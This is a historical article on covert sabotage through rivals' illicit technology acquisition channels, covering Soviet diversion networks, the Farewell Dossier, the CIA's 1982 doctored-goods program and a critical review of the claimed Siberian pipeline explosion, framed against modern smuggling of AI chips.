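# Feeding Defective Technology into a Rival's Illicit Acquisition Channels: From the Farewell Dossier to Smuggled AI Chips

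## How embargoed technology is acquired, and where a defective item can enter

Feeding defective technology into a rival's supply lines is a form of covert sabotage. A state learns what a rival is secretly buying, lets the purchase go through, and makes sure the goods fail after they arrive. The goods travel along an illicit acquisition channel, the chain of thieves, front companies, brokers and shippers through which a state or firm gets what it may not legally buy. A doctored item is a product, design or program deliberately altered to seem sound on receipt but fail or mislead later. The best-known case is a 1982 CIA program that drew on papers a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, had given to French intelligence. The smuggling of restricted AI chips into China has since raised the question of whether the method could work again.

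An earlier American effort was much cruder. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss, a former member of the National Security Council staff, describes how the Soviets tried to get an embargoed computer through a dummy corporation set up for that one transaction. The Commerce Department found out, and officials intercepted the shipping container and replaced the computer with sandbags and a note that Weiss declines to quote. He gives no date or names but places the story among events of the 1970s.

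The Christian Science Monitor's *US agencies vie in curbing exports* reports a similar story in more detail. On the evening of June 3, 1981, an electronics dealer named Dietmar Ulrichshofer pried open a crate in a Vienna warehouse, expecting American chip-making equipment, and found sand. US Customs agents had seized the equipment in Los Angeles. The agency and the goods both differ from Weiss's version, so these may be two episodes, or one that he misremembered. Either way, the buyer lost his equipment and learned as soon as he opened the crate that the Americans knew about him.

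A government that discovers an illicit purchase in progress can block it, watch it, replace the goods openly (as with the sand), or doctor them. Governments usually try to block the purchase, but often succeed only in part. In the winter of 1983–84, West German and Swedish customs officers caught a shipment of American VAX computers on its way to the Soviet Union but recovered only seven of fifteen containers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). Watching produces information and sometimes an arrest. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982) describes the case of Marc André De Geyter, a Belgian who tried to bribe an employee of a Virginia software company for its source code and said he was acting for the Soviet government. The FBI heard of it in May 1979, brought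 in an undercover agent, and arrested De Geyter at Kennedy Airport a year later. Eventually, though, a government that is only watching has to stop the deal or let the rival have the genuine goods.

Doctoring the goods avoids that choice. In the FBI's Operation Intering in the 1980s, an Austrian businessman sold the Soviet bloc millions of dollars' worth of electronics that the FBI had tampered with. According to NDTV, the buyers won praise for obtaining forbidden technology. A buyer who has been praised for a purchase uses the goods and buys more.

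### Export controls and diversion

An export control is a law that forbids the sale of certain goods to certain countries or users, or requires a license for it. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949. It had fifteen members in 1985: the United States, Japan and most of NATO. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* gives a peak of seventeen. Members agreed not to sell listed products and data to Communist countries without a special exception. Dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools caused much of the difficulty because they are equally useful in civilian factories and weapons plants.

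In March 1974 President Nixon approved revised export guidelines based on a study Weiss ran. They allowed somewhat more powerful computers to be sold to the Soviet bloc but barred the largest machines, which the Soviets could have used for nuclear weapons calculations and codebreaking. According to Weiss, this meant Soviet engineers could not buy the most powerful computers openly and would have to build their own, with whatever help espionage could provide.

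The most common way around an export control is diversion, the rerouting of lawfully sold goods to a forbidden buyer. Ulrichshofer, the man with the crate of sand, belonged to a diversion network run by a West German, Werner Bruchhausen. A website of collected documents, *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, reprints the Senate staff's summary of the case and a later court ruling. Bruchhausen incorporated a dozen front companies, firms whose apparent business hides the real customer, in Southern California. His agents assured American manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States, then described it on the export papers as "electrical" or "meters". They shipped it with a second set of invoices showing a tenth of its true value, so that customs officers would be less likely to open the crates. The goods went to West Germany, then usually through Switzerland or Austria to the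 Soviet bloc. Between 1977 and 1980 the network bought more than $10.5 million of electronics and made over 300 shipments without a proper license. An appeals court overturned Bruchhausen's wire fraud conviction in 1992, ruling that the manufacturers had received their full price and had no property right in where their products ended up.

CoCom dissolved in 1994, but national export controls remain. The most important ones for AI cover graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most powerful GPUs to China, and it has revised the rules several times. Smugglers divert these chips through third countries, much as Bruchhausen diverted memory testers.

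### One request, from the engineer's desk to the laboratory

The Soviet acquisition system is unusually well documented because the United States and its allies obtained its internal records. The fullest public description is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). One of its examples is a request from the early 1980s for an American memory-chip tester made by Fairchild's Xincom division.

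Such a request began with an engineer or scientist at a design bureau, an institute that developed Soviet weapons and their components. The bureau belonged to one of twelve defense-industrial ministries, in this case the Ministry of the Electronics Industry. The request went up to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), a small body of top executives from the weapons-producing ministries. According to *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology* (1988), by the CIA's Technology Transfer Assessment Center, the VPK ranked requests by how badly a particular weapons program needed the item and by how many programs could use it.

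If the VPK approved, the request became a "requirement" on a national list. Each entry listed the product, whether the ministry wanted a sample, documents, or both, the priority, the maximum price in rubles, and who was to get it. Some entries also named the Western firm and even the person who had the item. The sums could be large even for documents alone. The VPK allotted over 200,000 rubles, about $560,000, for selected research documents on American missile defense.

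Next the VPK assigned collectors, mainly the KGB and the GRU (military intelligence). The KGB's Directorate T handled this work and had roughly 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them were posted abroad as Line X, posing as science attachés or trade officials. Oleson (2024) cites a count of at least 77 agents and 42 "trusted contacts" working for Directorate T inside American companies and laboratories by 1975. The GRU had some 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their job. East European services, the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Foreign Trade also took assignments. The VPK assigned the memory tester to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

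What the collectors brought home passed through a clearinghouse called the Technical Center, inside the State Committee for Science and Technology. Directorate T had its own evaluators, and Vetrov was one. The ministries then judged what each item had been worth to them and reported the savings to the VPK, which sent an annual summary to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. In the case of the memory tester the result was good. Soviet engineers copied its design concepts and saved several hundred man-years of work, by the Office of the Secretary of Defense's account. (Investigators of the Bruchhausen network traced four testers of the same make to Hungary and East Germany. Nothing in the published record shows whether the copied machine came the same way.)

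### How often the requests succeeded

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and collectors met about a third of them. The VPK set aside half a billion rubles annually for this work, which Pentagon analysts converted to about $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Collectors obtained between 6,000 and 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified. Only a fifth of the documents were used in military research, compared with half of the hardware.

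These figures need some care because they rest on Soviet offices' assessments of their own success, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense itself notes that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings. The Office also published the figures to support tighter export controls.

Weiss gives a much higher success rate, writing that Line X had met two-thirds to three-fourths of its collection requirements. The two figures probably measure different things. The Pentagon's third is an annual rate for the whole VPK list, while Weiss is looking back over Line X's work since 1970. The VPK amended and reapproved old requests along with new ones, so an unmet requirement did not lapse at the end of the year. If every open request had a one-in-three chance of success each year and stayed on the list until filled, the share filled after *n* years would be 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 33 percent after one year,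 56 after two, 70 after three and 80 after four. Weiss's range corresponds to about three years on the list.

Alternatively, Weiss may have confused two figures when he wrote his account years later. The Pentagon also reports that the Soviet and East European intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the requirements that collectors filled in the late 1970s. That is the services' share of filled requirements rather than the rate at which requirements were filled, but it is close to Weiss's fraction. He names neither a period nor a total, so it is unclear whether he mixed them up. The annual figure of one third is safer to use.

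The two-thirds of requests that the KGB failed to fill were more useful to anyone planning to supply defective goods than the requests it filled. They were a fair guide to what the KGB would still be looking for the next year.

### Single samples and production equipment

The Soviets ran two acquisition programs, and a fault would spread differently through each. The VPK program, described above, sought single specimens and documents, mostly through espionage, for engineers to study and copy. The trade diversion program, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought equipment in quantity for direct use on production lines. In one year of the early 1970s it brought in 30 crystal pullers and 99 diffusion furnaces, both used in making chips. By the early 1980s the total for chip-making equipment had passed 2,500 major pieces. According to the Technology Transfer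 Assessment Center, the Soviets acquired samples while a weapon was still a concept, and export controls did little or nothing to prevent this. They bought in volume as the weapon neared production, when the controls could be effective.

Copying can spread a flaw from one sample to many devices. Soviet chip designers copied very faithfully, and their version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor even kept the part number. CIA director William Casey, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that Soviet integrated circuits reproduced the imperfections in some of the American samples. If Casey was right, a design flaw in one sample could have ended up in every chip copied from it, though a manufacturing defect in that sample would not have. Engineers who take a device apart to copy it also examine it more closely than any other customer would, so they may find the flaw.

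Production machinery is the opposite. A faulty furnace or tester affects only the output of its own line, so a saboteur needs either many machines or one at a bottleneck. Test equipment could be such a bottleneck. According to an expert's memorandum in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearings, it often sets the pace of a whole chip plant, and the lack of it can virtually shut one down.

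The Soviet Union also acquired finished components in bulk, perhaps as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year, to install directly in its equipment. A fault in one of these components stays in the unit that contains it. Smuggled GPUs belong in this group when the buyer only installs and uses them.

### Four conditions for a doctored item

A state that wants to exploit such a system must know what the rival wants, have access to the channel, supply an item that passes inspection, and make its failure look ordinary.

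The hardest thing to obtain is knowledge of what the buyer wants. Senate investigators wrote in 1982 that intelligence was the key to the Soviet "shopping list", but they were concerned with blocking acquisitions. Doctoring an item requires more detailed knowledge, because a customs officer can stop a crate on a general suspicion, whereas someone preparing a false version of a machine must know months ahead which model the buyer expects. The VPK's requirements were precise enough to show this. Polish intelligence officers who bought radar secrets from William Bell, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, asked for documents by the company's own identification numbers. Through most of the 1970s, though, Washington had no comparable knowledge of what the Soviets wanted, and Weiss recalls that officials met his requests for help with answers such as "no sources."

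Where a defective item can enter depends on the route. When an agent carries documents out of a laboratory, a false one can be planted only inside the laboratory. In a diversion chain, a defective item can be planted at the factory, at the exporter's warehouse, or with the freight forwarder or broker. The Soviets relied heavily on brokers for hire, who arranged the purchase, storage and shipping on their own and, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense notes, did not accept an intelligence service's discipline as an agent would. Using them kept Soviet officers out of court but left Moscow with little control over where the goods had been. The FBI used such a broker, an Austrian, in Intering. According to Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR*, a digest of a Politico article, he was already selling American technology in Europe when the FBI took him on,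 so the bureau did not have to invent a seller and wait for the Soviets to trust him.

Sandbags fail the inspection condition as soon as the buyer sees them. How much more convincing a doctored item must be depends on what the buyer does with it. A buyer who wants to copy the item will examine it most closely, while one who puts it straight into a machine may test it only briefly. Brokers sometimes handled the initial setup, testing and servicing of diverted equipment themselves, so the seller was also the one vouching for the goods.

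Illicit trade helps the saboteur meet the last condition, because its customers are used to bad goods and dishonest suppliers. Bruchhausen found that his own man in California was overcharging him by 10 to 20 percent, and an associate put the total embezzled at about $800,000. *Treating Smugglers as Spies* (Soldatov, 2012) describes a case in which the FSB, Russia's security service, complained that smuggled American microchips performed poorly, treated this as the supplier's fault and demanded replacements. As long as an innocent or merely criminal explanation stays believable, the state behind a doctored item can disown the act.

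Weiss did not regard this condition as essential. He argued that if the KGB learned of the tampering, it would start to doubt everything Line X collected, so the operation would succeed even after exposure. He may be right, but the channel would then be of little further use for delivering doctored goods, and any lasting damage would come from the buyer's distrust.

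## The CIA program of 1982 and what is known of its results

The CIA could attempt such an operation in 1982 because a KGB officer had supplied a detailed account of what Soviet collectors were looking for, which Washington had lacked through the 1970s. His documents are well attested, but much less is certain about what the CIA did with them. Almost no public records of the program exist, and nearly everyone who has described it either worked with its inventor, Gus Weiss, or relied on people who did.

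### How the documents reached Washington

Vladimir Vetrov's connection with French intelligence began with a car accident. The KGB had posted him to Paris in 1965 to collect technology, and in the summer of 1970 he drove drunk into a light pole. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, writes that Vetrov feared the consequences and called Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF, who helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Prévost also worked with the DST, France's counterespionage service. Vetrov went home at the end of that year to evaluate the material Line X collected for Directorate T. He grew disillusioned with Soviet life, and in 1980 he contacted Prévost again and offered to spy.

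Vetrov wanted to deal with the DST, France's domestic intelligence agency, because he believed that the KGB had penetrated the French foreign intelligence service. The DST was poorly equipped to work in Moscow and had to improvise. Its first go-between was a French businessman, followed by a military attaché and his wife, who exchanged shopping baskets with Vetrov in a Moscow market. According to Oleson, the CIA gave the French a camera disguised as a pen and helped them watch for the KGB, but he does not say when. If this help came early, some CIA officers knew that France had a source in Moscow before President Reagan did. Vetrov never asked for money or a new life in the West, and his French control officer remembered him as "uncontrollable".

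Between the spring of 1981 and February 1982 Vetrov passed on about 4,000 documents (Oleson says 4,000 pages), which French intelligence labeled the Farewell Dossier. They included a list of the Soviet organizations that collected technology and Directorate T's own summaries of its goals, achievements and unfilled objectives. In the files Weiss counted the names of more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Oleson gives 250 officers in one place, and in NPR's *Thirty Years Later, Say Hello To “Operation Farewell”* Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, speaks of some 400 names. Weiss's figure is the most reliable of the three because he read the files at the time.

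President Mitterrand told Reagan about the source in July 1981, at an economic summit near Ottawa. Allen was there, and The American Spectator's *The Extraordinary Case of Farewell* is evidently his recollection. Mitterrand had recently taken four Communists into his cabinet, and Western governments were unsure of him. He asked for a private talk, with one aide present for each president, and offered Reagan the material, which went through Vice President Bush to the CIA. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who joined the National Security Council staff the following January, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the files arrived in August and "immediately caused a storm", a passage quoted in The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*.

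The files gave details of what Weiss had only guessed from odd incidents. Line X had been placing its own people in the Soviet delegations that toured American firms during détente. About a third of one agricultural delegation of 100 were known or suspected intelligence officers, and one visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The files also showed, according to Oleson, that Soviet computing was much further behind than the CIA had thought. This made it easier to pass off a faulty machine, since engineers who are a decade behind are less able to inspect what they receive.

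Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, set up to test whether France would share what it got. Specialists who studied the documents France had obtained believed they were authentic internal accounts of the VPK's work, according to Stephen Meyer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who is quoted in a press report in the CIA's online reading room. Western police later arrested spies on Vetrov's leads, which is stronger evidence that he was genuine.

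### Weiss's proposal and the people who knew of it

Reagan asked CIA director William Casey to find a clandestine use for the material, according to Reed's account in Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004). Casey's analysts worked on the question for months. The usual response would have been to expel the officers Vetrov had named, but doing so at once would have left their American and European agents undiscovered and might have alerted the KGB to its leak.

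Weiss, an economist from outside the CIA, had spent much of the 1970s collecting evidence of Soviet technology theft with an informal circle of about thirty analysts and scientists, which he called the American Tradecraft Society. He also had good relations with the French, who gave him the Legion of Honor in 1975 for his help with a Franco-American jet-engine venture. He read the Farewell files in October and November 1981. In January 1982 he went to see Casey and proposed supplying Line X with doctored versions of the products on its list. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan approved it.

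In Weiss's brief account, the CIA's project leader and his staff began by comparing the requirements in the dossier with export license applications and other intelligence. Weiss does not say why the applications were useful, but a likely reason is that a little-known foreign firm asking to buy a machine on the Soviet list might well be a front for the real customer. American companies then helped to prepare altered versions of products the Soviets wanted, and the agencies arranged for Line X's collectors to find them. The FBI handled operations inside the United States, the CIA handled those abroad, and the Pentagon contributed misleading military information.

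According to Oleson, who draws on Alex French's WIRED profile of his friend Weiss, Casey briefed only four people after Reagan approved the plan: the secretaries of state, defense and commerce, and the director of the FBI. He deliberately kept it from everyone else at the State Department, from Congress, and from James Baker and Michael Deaver, the two White House aides he considered most attached to détente. Any of them might have leaked the plan or talked Reagan out of it. The task force also bypassed senior CIA officials who doubted the plan.

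This secrecy is a large part of why the program is hard to judge now. Oleson writes that the operation had no paper trail, and no one has published an order, a budget or a list of deliveries. The closest available documents are the Reagan administration's declassified directives on the Soviet economy. Weiss says that Vetrov's reports influenced one of them, National Security Decision Directive 75 of January 1983, which set out overall policy toward the Soviet Union, but the influence he describes was an emphasis on preventing the loss of technology.

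### The loss of Vetrov

In February 1982, within weeks of Weiss's meeting with Casey, Vetrov missed a rendezvous in Moscow. He had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death and also stabbed his mistress, who survived. A court sentenced him to twelve years. The KGB discovered his espionage only afterwards, and Oleson attributes the discovery to a careless letter Vetrov wrote to his wife. Weiss and Oleson both date his execution to 1983, but later biographies date it to January 1985.

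Oleson writes that the first shipments left a few months after the program began in early 1982. If so, Vetrov was already in custody when the first doctored item reached Moscow, and the CIA could not have fed the Soviets bad technology through him, as one version in the NPR interview has it. The timing also counts against a complaint that Oleson attributes to the French, that the CIA exposed Vetrov, because goods that had not yet arrived could not have given him away. The plan would certainly have put him at risk had he stayed in place, since repeated failures among items on a list he had handled would have pointed to his office.

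The CIA was left with a list that nobody was updating. Reed describes it as covering the next few years, so it would have lost its value slowly. If collectors went on filling a third of the open requests each year, about 44 percent of the list would still have been open in early 1984, though the list would have lacked any new requests.

Losing Vetrov as a source on the program's results probably mattered more. He could have told the CIA whether Soviet engineers had accepted a doctored machine, whether it had failed, and whom they blamed. Without him, the agency needed another source for this information. Weiss writes that the program had "great success" but does not mention such a source.

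### Weiss's list of doctored goods

Weiss lists five kinds of item: computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment, turbines on a gas pipeline, defective plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, false information about military projects, and the design of the Soviet space shuttle. He gives no dates, quantities or factory names.

It is unclear how much of the list is Weiss's own testimony. He introduces the program with the phrase "as was later reported" and attributes the report to the magazine *Aviation Week*. His notes also cite *Victory*, a 1995 book by Peter Schweizer about Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union. Weiss may have cited these sources to get his article cleared, because former officials can often confirm only what is already in print. He may also have been repeating what others had written.

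The false military information has the best support. In 1986, *Aviation Week* reported that the Defense Department had been deliberately misstating performance standards and other technical data for more than two years, according to Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers*. The false data covered high-speed microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defense program. Four senators took the matter to a Senate select committee. In 1993, four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that the SDI project had run a deception program to feed the Soviets "half-truths and lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. Both reports appeared before Weiss's article.

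The press reports describe a different operation from the one Weiss proposed to Casey. In them, the Pentagon falsified data that anyone could look up, so Line X did not have to steal it. The operation also began later, since "more than two years" before 1986 reaches back to about 1983, and Reagan announced SDI only in March of that year. The Moscow Times says that *Aviation Week* also printed some details of flawed technology, but Time's summary mentions only false data. The two press reports make it likely that the Reagan administration misled Soviet planners about its weapons, but they add little evidence that it sold them defective machines.

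The only further detail about the chips comes from William Safire's newspaper column on the affair, which ran in the Taipei Times (2004). Safire says the CIA had the chips designed to pass Soviet quality tests and then fail in operation. He had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon White House, and his column drew on Reed's memoir, which came out shortly afterward, so he is hardly an independent source.

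In *The Fifty-Year Wound*, which Oleson quotes in a note, the historian Derek Leebaert writes that the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip testers in Rotterdam, after it had been modified to work as expected for "a few trust-winning months". Leebaert names a firm, a port and a machine, which is more detail than Weiss gives for any item. A tester would also have been a sensible choice, because it was a likely bottleneck in a chip plant. If the story belongs to 1982, the president was Fred Bucy, who had led a Pentagon study of technology exports in 1976 and had reason to be sympathetic. But the quoted passage gives neither a date nor a source for the story. Leebaert has since written an article about Weiss, so this story too may have come from Weiss.

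No second source confirms the account of the turbines. Reed describes sabotage of a Siberian gas pipeline, but he says the CIA altered the control software. The next section discusses his claim that the pipeline exploded. Oleson lists both turbines and software, as if the two accounts described separate deliveries, but they could equally be different recollections of the same delivery.

No independent evidence supports the claims about the plans for the chemical plants and the tractor factory either. Oleson repeats the claim about the factory plans and adds that corrupted software disrupted output at various factories. He does not identify the factories, and Weiss's article does not mention software in factories.

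Allen's evidence needs more care because he was a senior official and spoke of the program before Reed's memoir appeared. In the Miller Center's *Richard Allen Oral History*, he says that the administration fed the Soviets "bad computer technology, bad oil drilling technology" and let them waste time and money on it. *Briefing Materials* (Roberts, 2002), which a researcher prepared for the interview, dates it to May 28, 2002. Oil drilling is not on Weiss's list, but it fits what Weiss was thinking about at the time. He told Alex French that old drilling methods could not reach Soviet gas reserves and that American firms had a near monopoly on the licenses for the equipment needed.

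Allen did not witness the operation, though. He left office in early January 1982, and he writes in The American Spectator that Weiss came up with the idea after that. In the oral history he credits his successor, William Clark, along with Norman Bailey and others on the staff, and does not mention Weiss or Vetrov in that passage. By 2002 he could also have read Weiss's article, and he recommends Schweizer's book elsewhere in the same interview. He had hired several of these people and knew them well, so his claim that there was a program to pass bad technology deserves some weight. His details are less reliable, since in the summer of 2011 he put the force of the pipeline explosion at nearly three kilotons in print and at five on the radio.

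A program of some kind probably existed. Weiss published his account in the CIA's journal, Reed said that the agency had cleared his, and the FBI's Operation Intering shows that American agencies were prepared to sell the Soviet bloc tampered electronics in the same decade. Agency clearance means that a text gives away no secrets, so it is little evidence that the text is accurate. How many items the CIA passed, and what became of them, is less certain.

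The poor state of Soviet industry makes the program's effects even harder to judge. Weiss himself describes Soviet plants as badly organized, with poor quality control, so a tractor factory could lose output for a month without any sabotage. Leebaert writes that when a factory broke down its manager took the blame, and that the KGB answered complaints by insisting that the technology was the best in the West. One would expect much the same whether the operation had worked or the machines were sound and the factory was badly run.

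### The Soviet space shuttle

In the middle of his account of planted material, Weiss writes that the Soviet space shuttle "was a rejected NASA design". Oleson lists the shuttle as part of the operation and adds that it never flew. But the Soviet orbiter, Buran, flew on November 15, 1988. It went around the Earth twice without a crew and landed itself on a runway at Baikonur. It never flew again, and the program ended in 1993, which may be what Oleson had in mind.

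The CIA program also came too late to have planted the design. The Soviet government ordered the shuttle in February 1976, and its engineers chose the basic layout that year, well before Vetrov gave the French anything. By the time Weiss met Casey, the Soviets were already building airframes. Buran closely resembles the orbiter NASA flew, which would be surprising if the Soviets had worked from a design NASA had rejected.

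Weiss seems to have heard the claim from James Fletcher, who ran NASA from 1971 to 1977, when the agency chose its own design, and again in the late 1980s. Fletcher may have meant that Soviet engineers had studied NASA's discarded concepts from the early 1970s. That would have been ordinary copying, years before the CIA planned to interfere with it.

False data about particular parts of the shuttle could still have reached the Soviets later. On its face, however, a letter to NASA from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, shows the agency using its knowledge of Soviet requirements to protect genuine data. McMahon praises NASA for beginning to restrict sensitive data and promises to send a list of the Soviet requirements that concerned NASA. The letter probably dates from late 1983 or 1984, because it refers to a recent law that let the Pentagon withhold technical data from the public.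 It does not rule out deception, since anyone planting false data would also want the real data locked away.

### Whether the KGB found out

Weiss writes that the program was never detected. Reed, who worked with him, writes that "in time the Soviets came to understand that they had been stealing bogus technology". Both can be true only if Weiss meant that the program went undetected while the Soviets were still acquiring the goods.

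Oleson says that two American traitors gave away parts of the operation. In his account, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, told the KGB that the Americans had a source on Line X and were possibly feeding the Soviet Union shuttle data. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, reported that the FBI was investigating many firms over technology leaks, and later identified Weiss as the man behind the sabotage. Oleson describes most of this alongside Vetrov's disappearance in early 1982, which gives the impression that the KGB learned of the operation at about that time.

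The KGB could not have learned of the program from Ames or Hanssen at the time. Ames first sold secrets to the KGB in April 1985. Hanssen began spying for Soviet military intelligence in 1979, but he stopped around 1981, before Casey's program began, and resumed only in October 1985. Oleson places Hanssen at a meeting where Weiss briefed the FBI's director on the operation, but if Hanssen was there, he was not in contact with Moscow for some time afterwards. Both men may eventually have told the KGB about the program, but that would have been at least three years after it started, too late to protect Soviet buyers from the first deliveries.

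Oleson's source for these claims is also poor. He cites a documentary on YouTube, and he relies on the same film for a scene in which a Soviet official visits France in January 1983 and convinces a "French Premier Picard" that Vetrov had been a CIA plant. The French prime minister at the time was Pierre Mauroy. This is evidently one of the factual errors that, according to Oleson's editorial note, the article may contain.

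By 1985 the KGB could have learned from public sources, without a traitor's help, that its list was in Western hands. In December 1983 the head of the DST's Soviet section described in a French defense journal what the service had learned from Vetrov, and French television and *Le Monde* carried the story in 1985. These disclosures could have led a careful officer in Directorate T to wonder about recent deliveries, even if they did not mention doctored goods.

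Weiss could not easily have known whether anyone on the Soviet side became suspicious. Detection would have happened inside the KGB or in a Soviet laboratory, and the Americans had lost the only source there who is known to have reported on such things. Weiss could fairly have said only that he had seen no sign of detection.

### The expulsions

The other use of the dossier left far more evidence. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments about Line X. Weiss says this led to the "expulsion or compromise" of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Oleson counts 47 Soviet officials expelled by France, another 150 expelled by other countries over the next year, and 200 more whom the KGB hurriedly recalled before anyone could arrest or expel them.

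Oleson's first two figures add up to 197, close to Weiss's total, although Weiss also counts the agents whom the officers ran. All three of Oleson's figures add up to 397, which may well be the source of Allen's "nearly 400" expelled KGB agents. If so, Allen was counting the recalls as expulsions. If the Pentagon was right that fewer than 300 Line X officers were serving abroad, some of the 397 must have come from other parts of Soviet intelligence, or the figures overlap.

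Despite this uncertainty, the evidence for the expulsions is much stronger than the evidence for the doctored goods. France announced its expulsions in April 1983. Vetrov's information also led investigators to individual agents. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, had given the KGB information on the Ariane rocket. Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, had passed on specifications of the Tornado fighter. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, had spied for Moscow for twenty years before his arrest in New York. Many of the stolen technical reports in the dossier showed when and where the KGB had obtained them, which helped investigators find the people responsible.

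The expulsions also conflicted with the supply of doctored goods, because an expelled officer could no longer steal anything, including the machines the CIA had prepared for him. The officials in charge seem to have understood this. In Oleson's account, Weiss told the FBI director only after the pipeline explosion that the bureau was free to move against Line X's sources. If the first shipments left in the spring or summer of 1982, the operation had roughly a year before France expelled the 47 officials. Independent brokers and Soviet military intelligence could still have carried doctored goods after that, but the collectors whose requirements the CIA knew best were leaving.

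From 1983 on, Soviet industry was dealing with the loss of its collectors and with tighter Western controls, so its later difficulties with technology are weak evidence that the doctored goods had much effect. Weiss's claim that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover" is too strong. East European services, which by Oleson's account supplied about half of Line X's material, remained in place after the Soviet officers were expelled. The Soviet bloc was also still buying embargoed electronics through brokers later in the decade.

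Weiss ends his article by summing up Vetrov's contribution. He credits Vetrov with the collapse of a crucial Soviet collection program and with NATO's effort to protect its technology, but does not mention the doctored goods in this summary.

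## Did doctored software blow up a Soviet gas pipeline?

The most famous result attributed to the CIA's program is an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed described it in his March 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, and nearly every later account is based on his. A Siberian pipeline probably caught fire in 1982, but the evidence that software was responsible is very weak, and the pipeline in Reed's account was still under construction.

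### What Reed claimed

The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry gas from the Urengoi field in northwestern Siberia to Western Europe. In the passage from his book that Nextgov printed, Reed writes that Soviet officials bought computers for it on the open market but needed software to run the valves, compressors and storage sites. When the United States refused to sell it, the KGB sent someone to steal it from a Canadian supplier. American intelligence, alerted by Vetrov's documents, altered the program with the help of "some outraged Canadians" before the KGB got it. Reed names neither the company nor any of the Canadians.

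The altered program was a Trojan horse, software that does what its user expects while hiding a second function. It ran the pipeline normally for "a decent interval" and then reset pump speeds and valves, raising the pressure far above what the joints and welds could bear. In a 2004 interview that Oleson quotes, Reed gave the interval as four or five months and described the trigger as an instruction to run a pressure test. He said the Americans had expected the line to leak all the way from Siberia to Germany, but "the welds all blew apart."

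Reed calls the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space." Infrared satellites detected it, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, feared a missile launch. The Air Force's chief of intelligence rated it at three kilotons, about a fifth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. He was puzzled that the Vela satellites, which watched for nuclear tests, had detected no electromagnetic pulse. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry, but Reed writes that it took Weiss another twenty years to tell him why.

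Reed was on the National Security Council staff at the time, so he may remember the alarm firsthand. But he had no direct part in the sabotage, and his account draws on Weiss's unpublished notes and quotes them in places. Weiss died in November 2003, before the book appeared and gave reporters reason to ask him about it. Reed also writes that the pipeline crossed Kazakhstan, when it ran through Russia and Ukraine. The mistake is small, but he evidently did not know the project well.

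Weiss's own 1996 article mentions only the flawed turbines, not pipeline software or an explosion. Turbines drive the compressors that push gas along a pipeline, so a faulty one would normally slow the flow rather than burst the pipe. The CIA may have stopped Weiss from publishing more, then become less strict by the time Reed asked for clearance. The turbine story may also have grown over the years, either in Weiss's notes or in Reed's use of them. The notes might help settle this, but Weiss gave them only to friends and colleagues.

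### Where the later versions come from

William Safire's column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, came first, in the New York Times of February 2, 2004. Almost everything he says about the pipeline is also in Reed's passage, but Safire dates the blast to June 1982. The sentence giving that date survives in a copy of the column posted by a forum user called Igal.

Hoffman (2004), *Reagan Approved Plan to Sabotage Soviets*, put the story on the front page of The Washington Post on February 27. A reprint, The Washington Post's *Book reveals sabotage by CIA*, shows that Hoffman relied on Reed's book, an interview in which Reed dated the blast to the summer of 1982, and Weiss's article for the background on Vetrov. Critics of the operation also accepted that it had worked. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, called it "criminal stupidity" in a column that took the explosion as fact.

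A third date comes from the National Security Archive, a private group in Washington that collects declassified documents. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*, a post on its blog Unredacted, puts the blast "around Halloween 1982" without giving a source. It also says the explosion had one-seventh the force of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 21 kilotons, so this is Reed's three-kiloton figure restated. An engineering blog on GlobalSpec gives the same fraction. The Archive's staff wrote that they had found no government documents on the explosion and relied largely on Reed.

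In a passage that Totten (2007) reproduces, Tim Weiner's history of the CIA calls the wider operation "a smashing success." Weiner's notes for the passage cite Weiss's article and the interview with Richard Allen, who had left office before the program began. Oleson's 2024 article adds that Soviet officials had tried to buy the control technology at a trade show in Texas, and that the KGB's chief and Brezhnev were pleased with how the pipeline ran. Oleson still relies on Reed for the claim of an explosion and admits in his notes that scholars doubt it.

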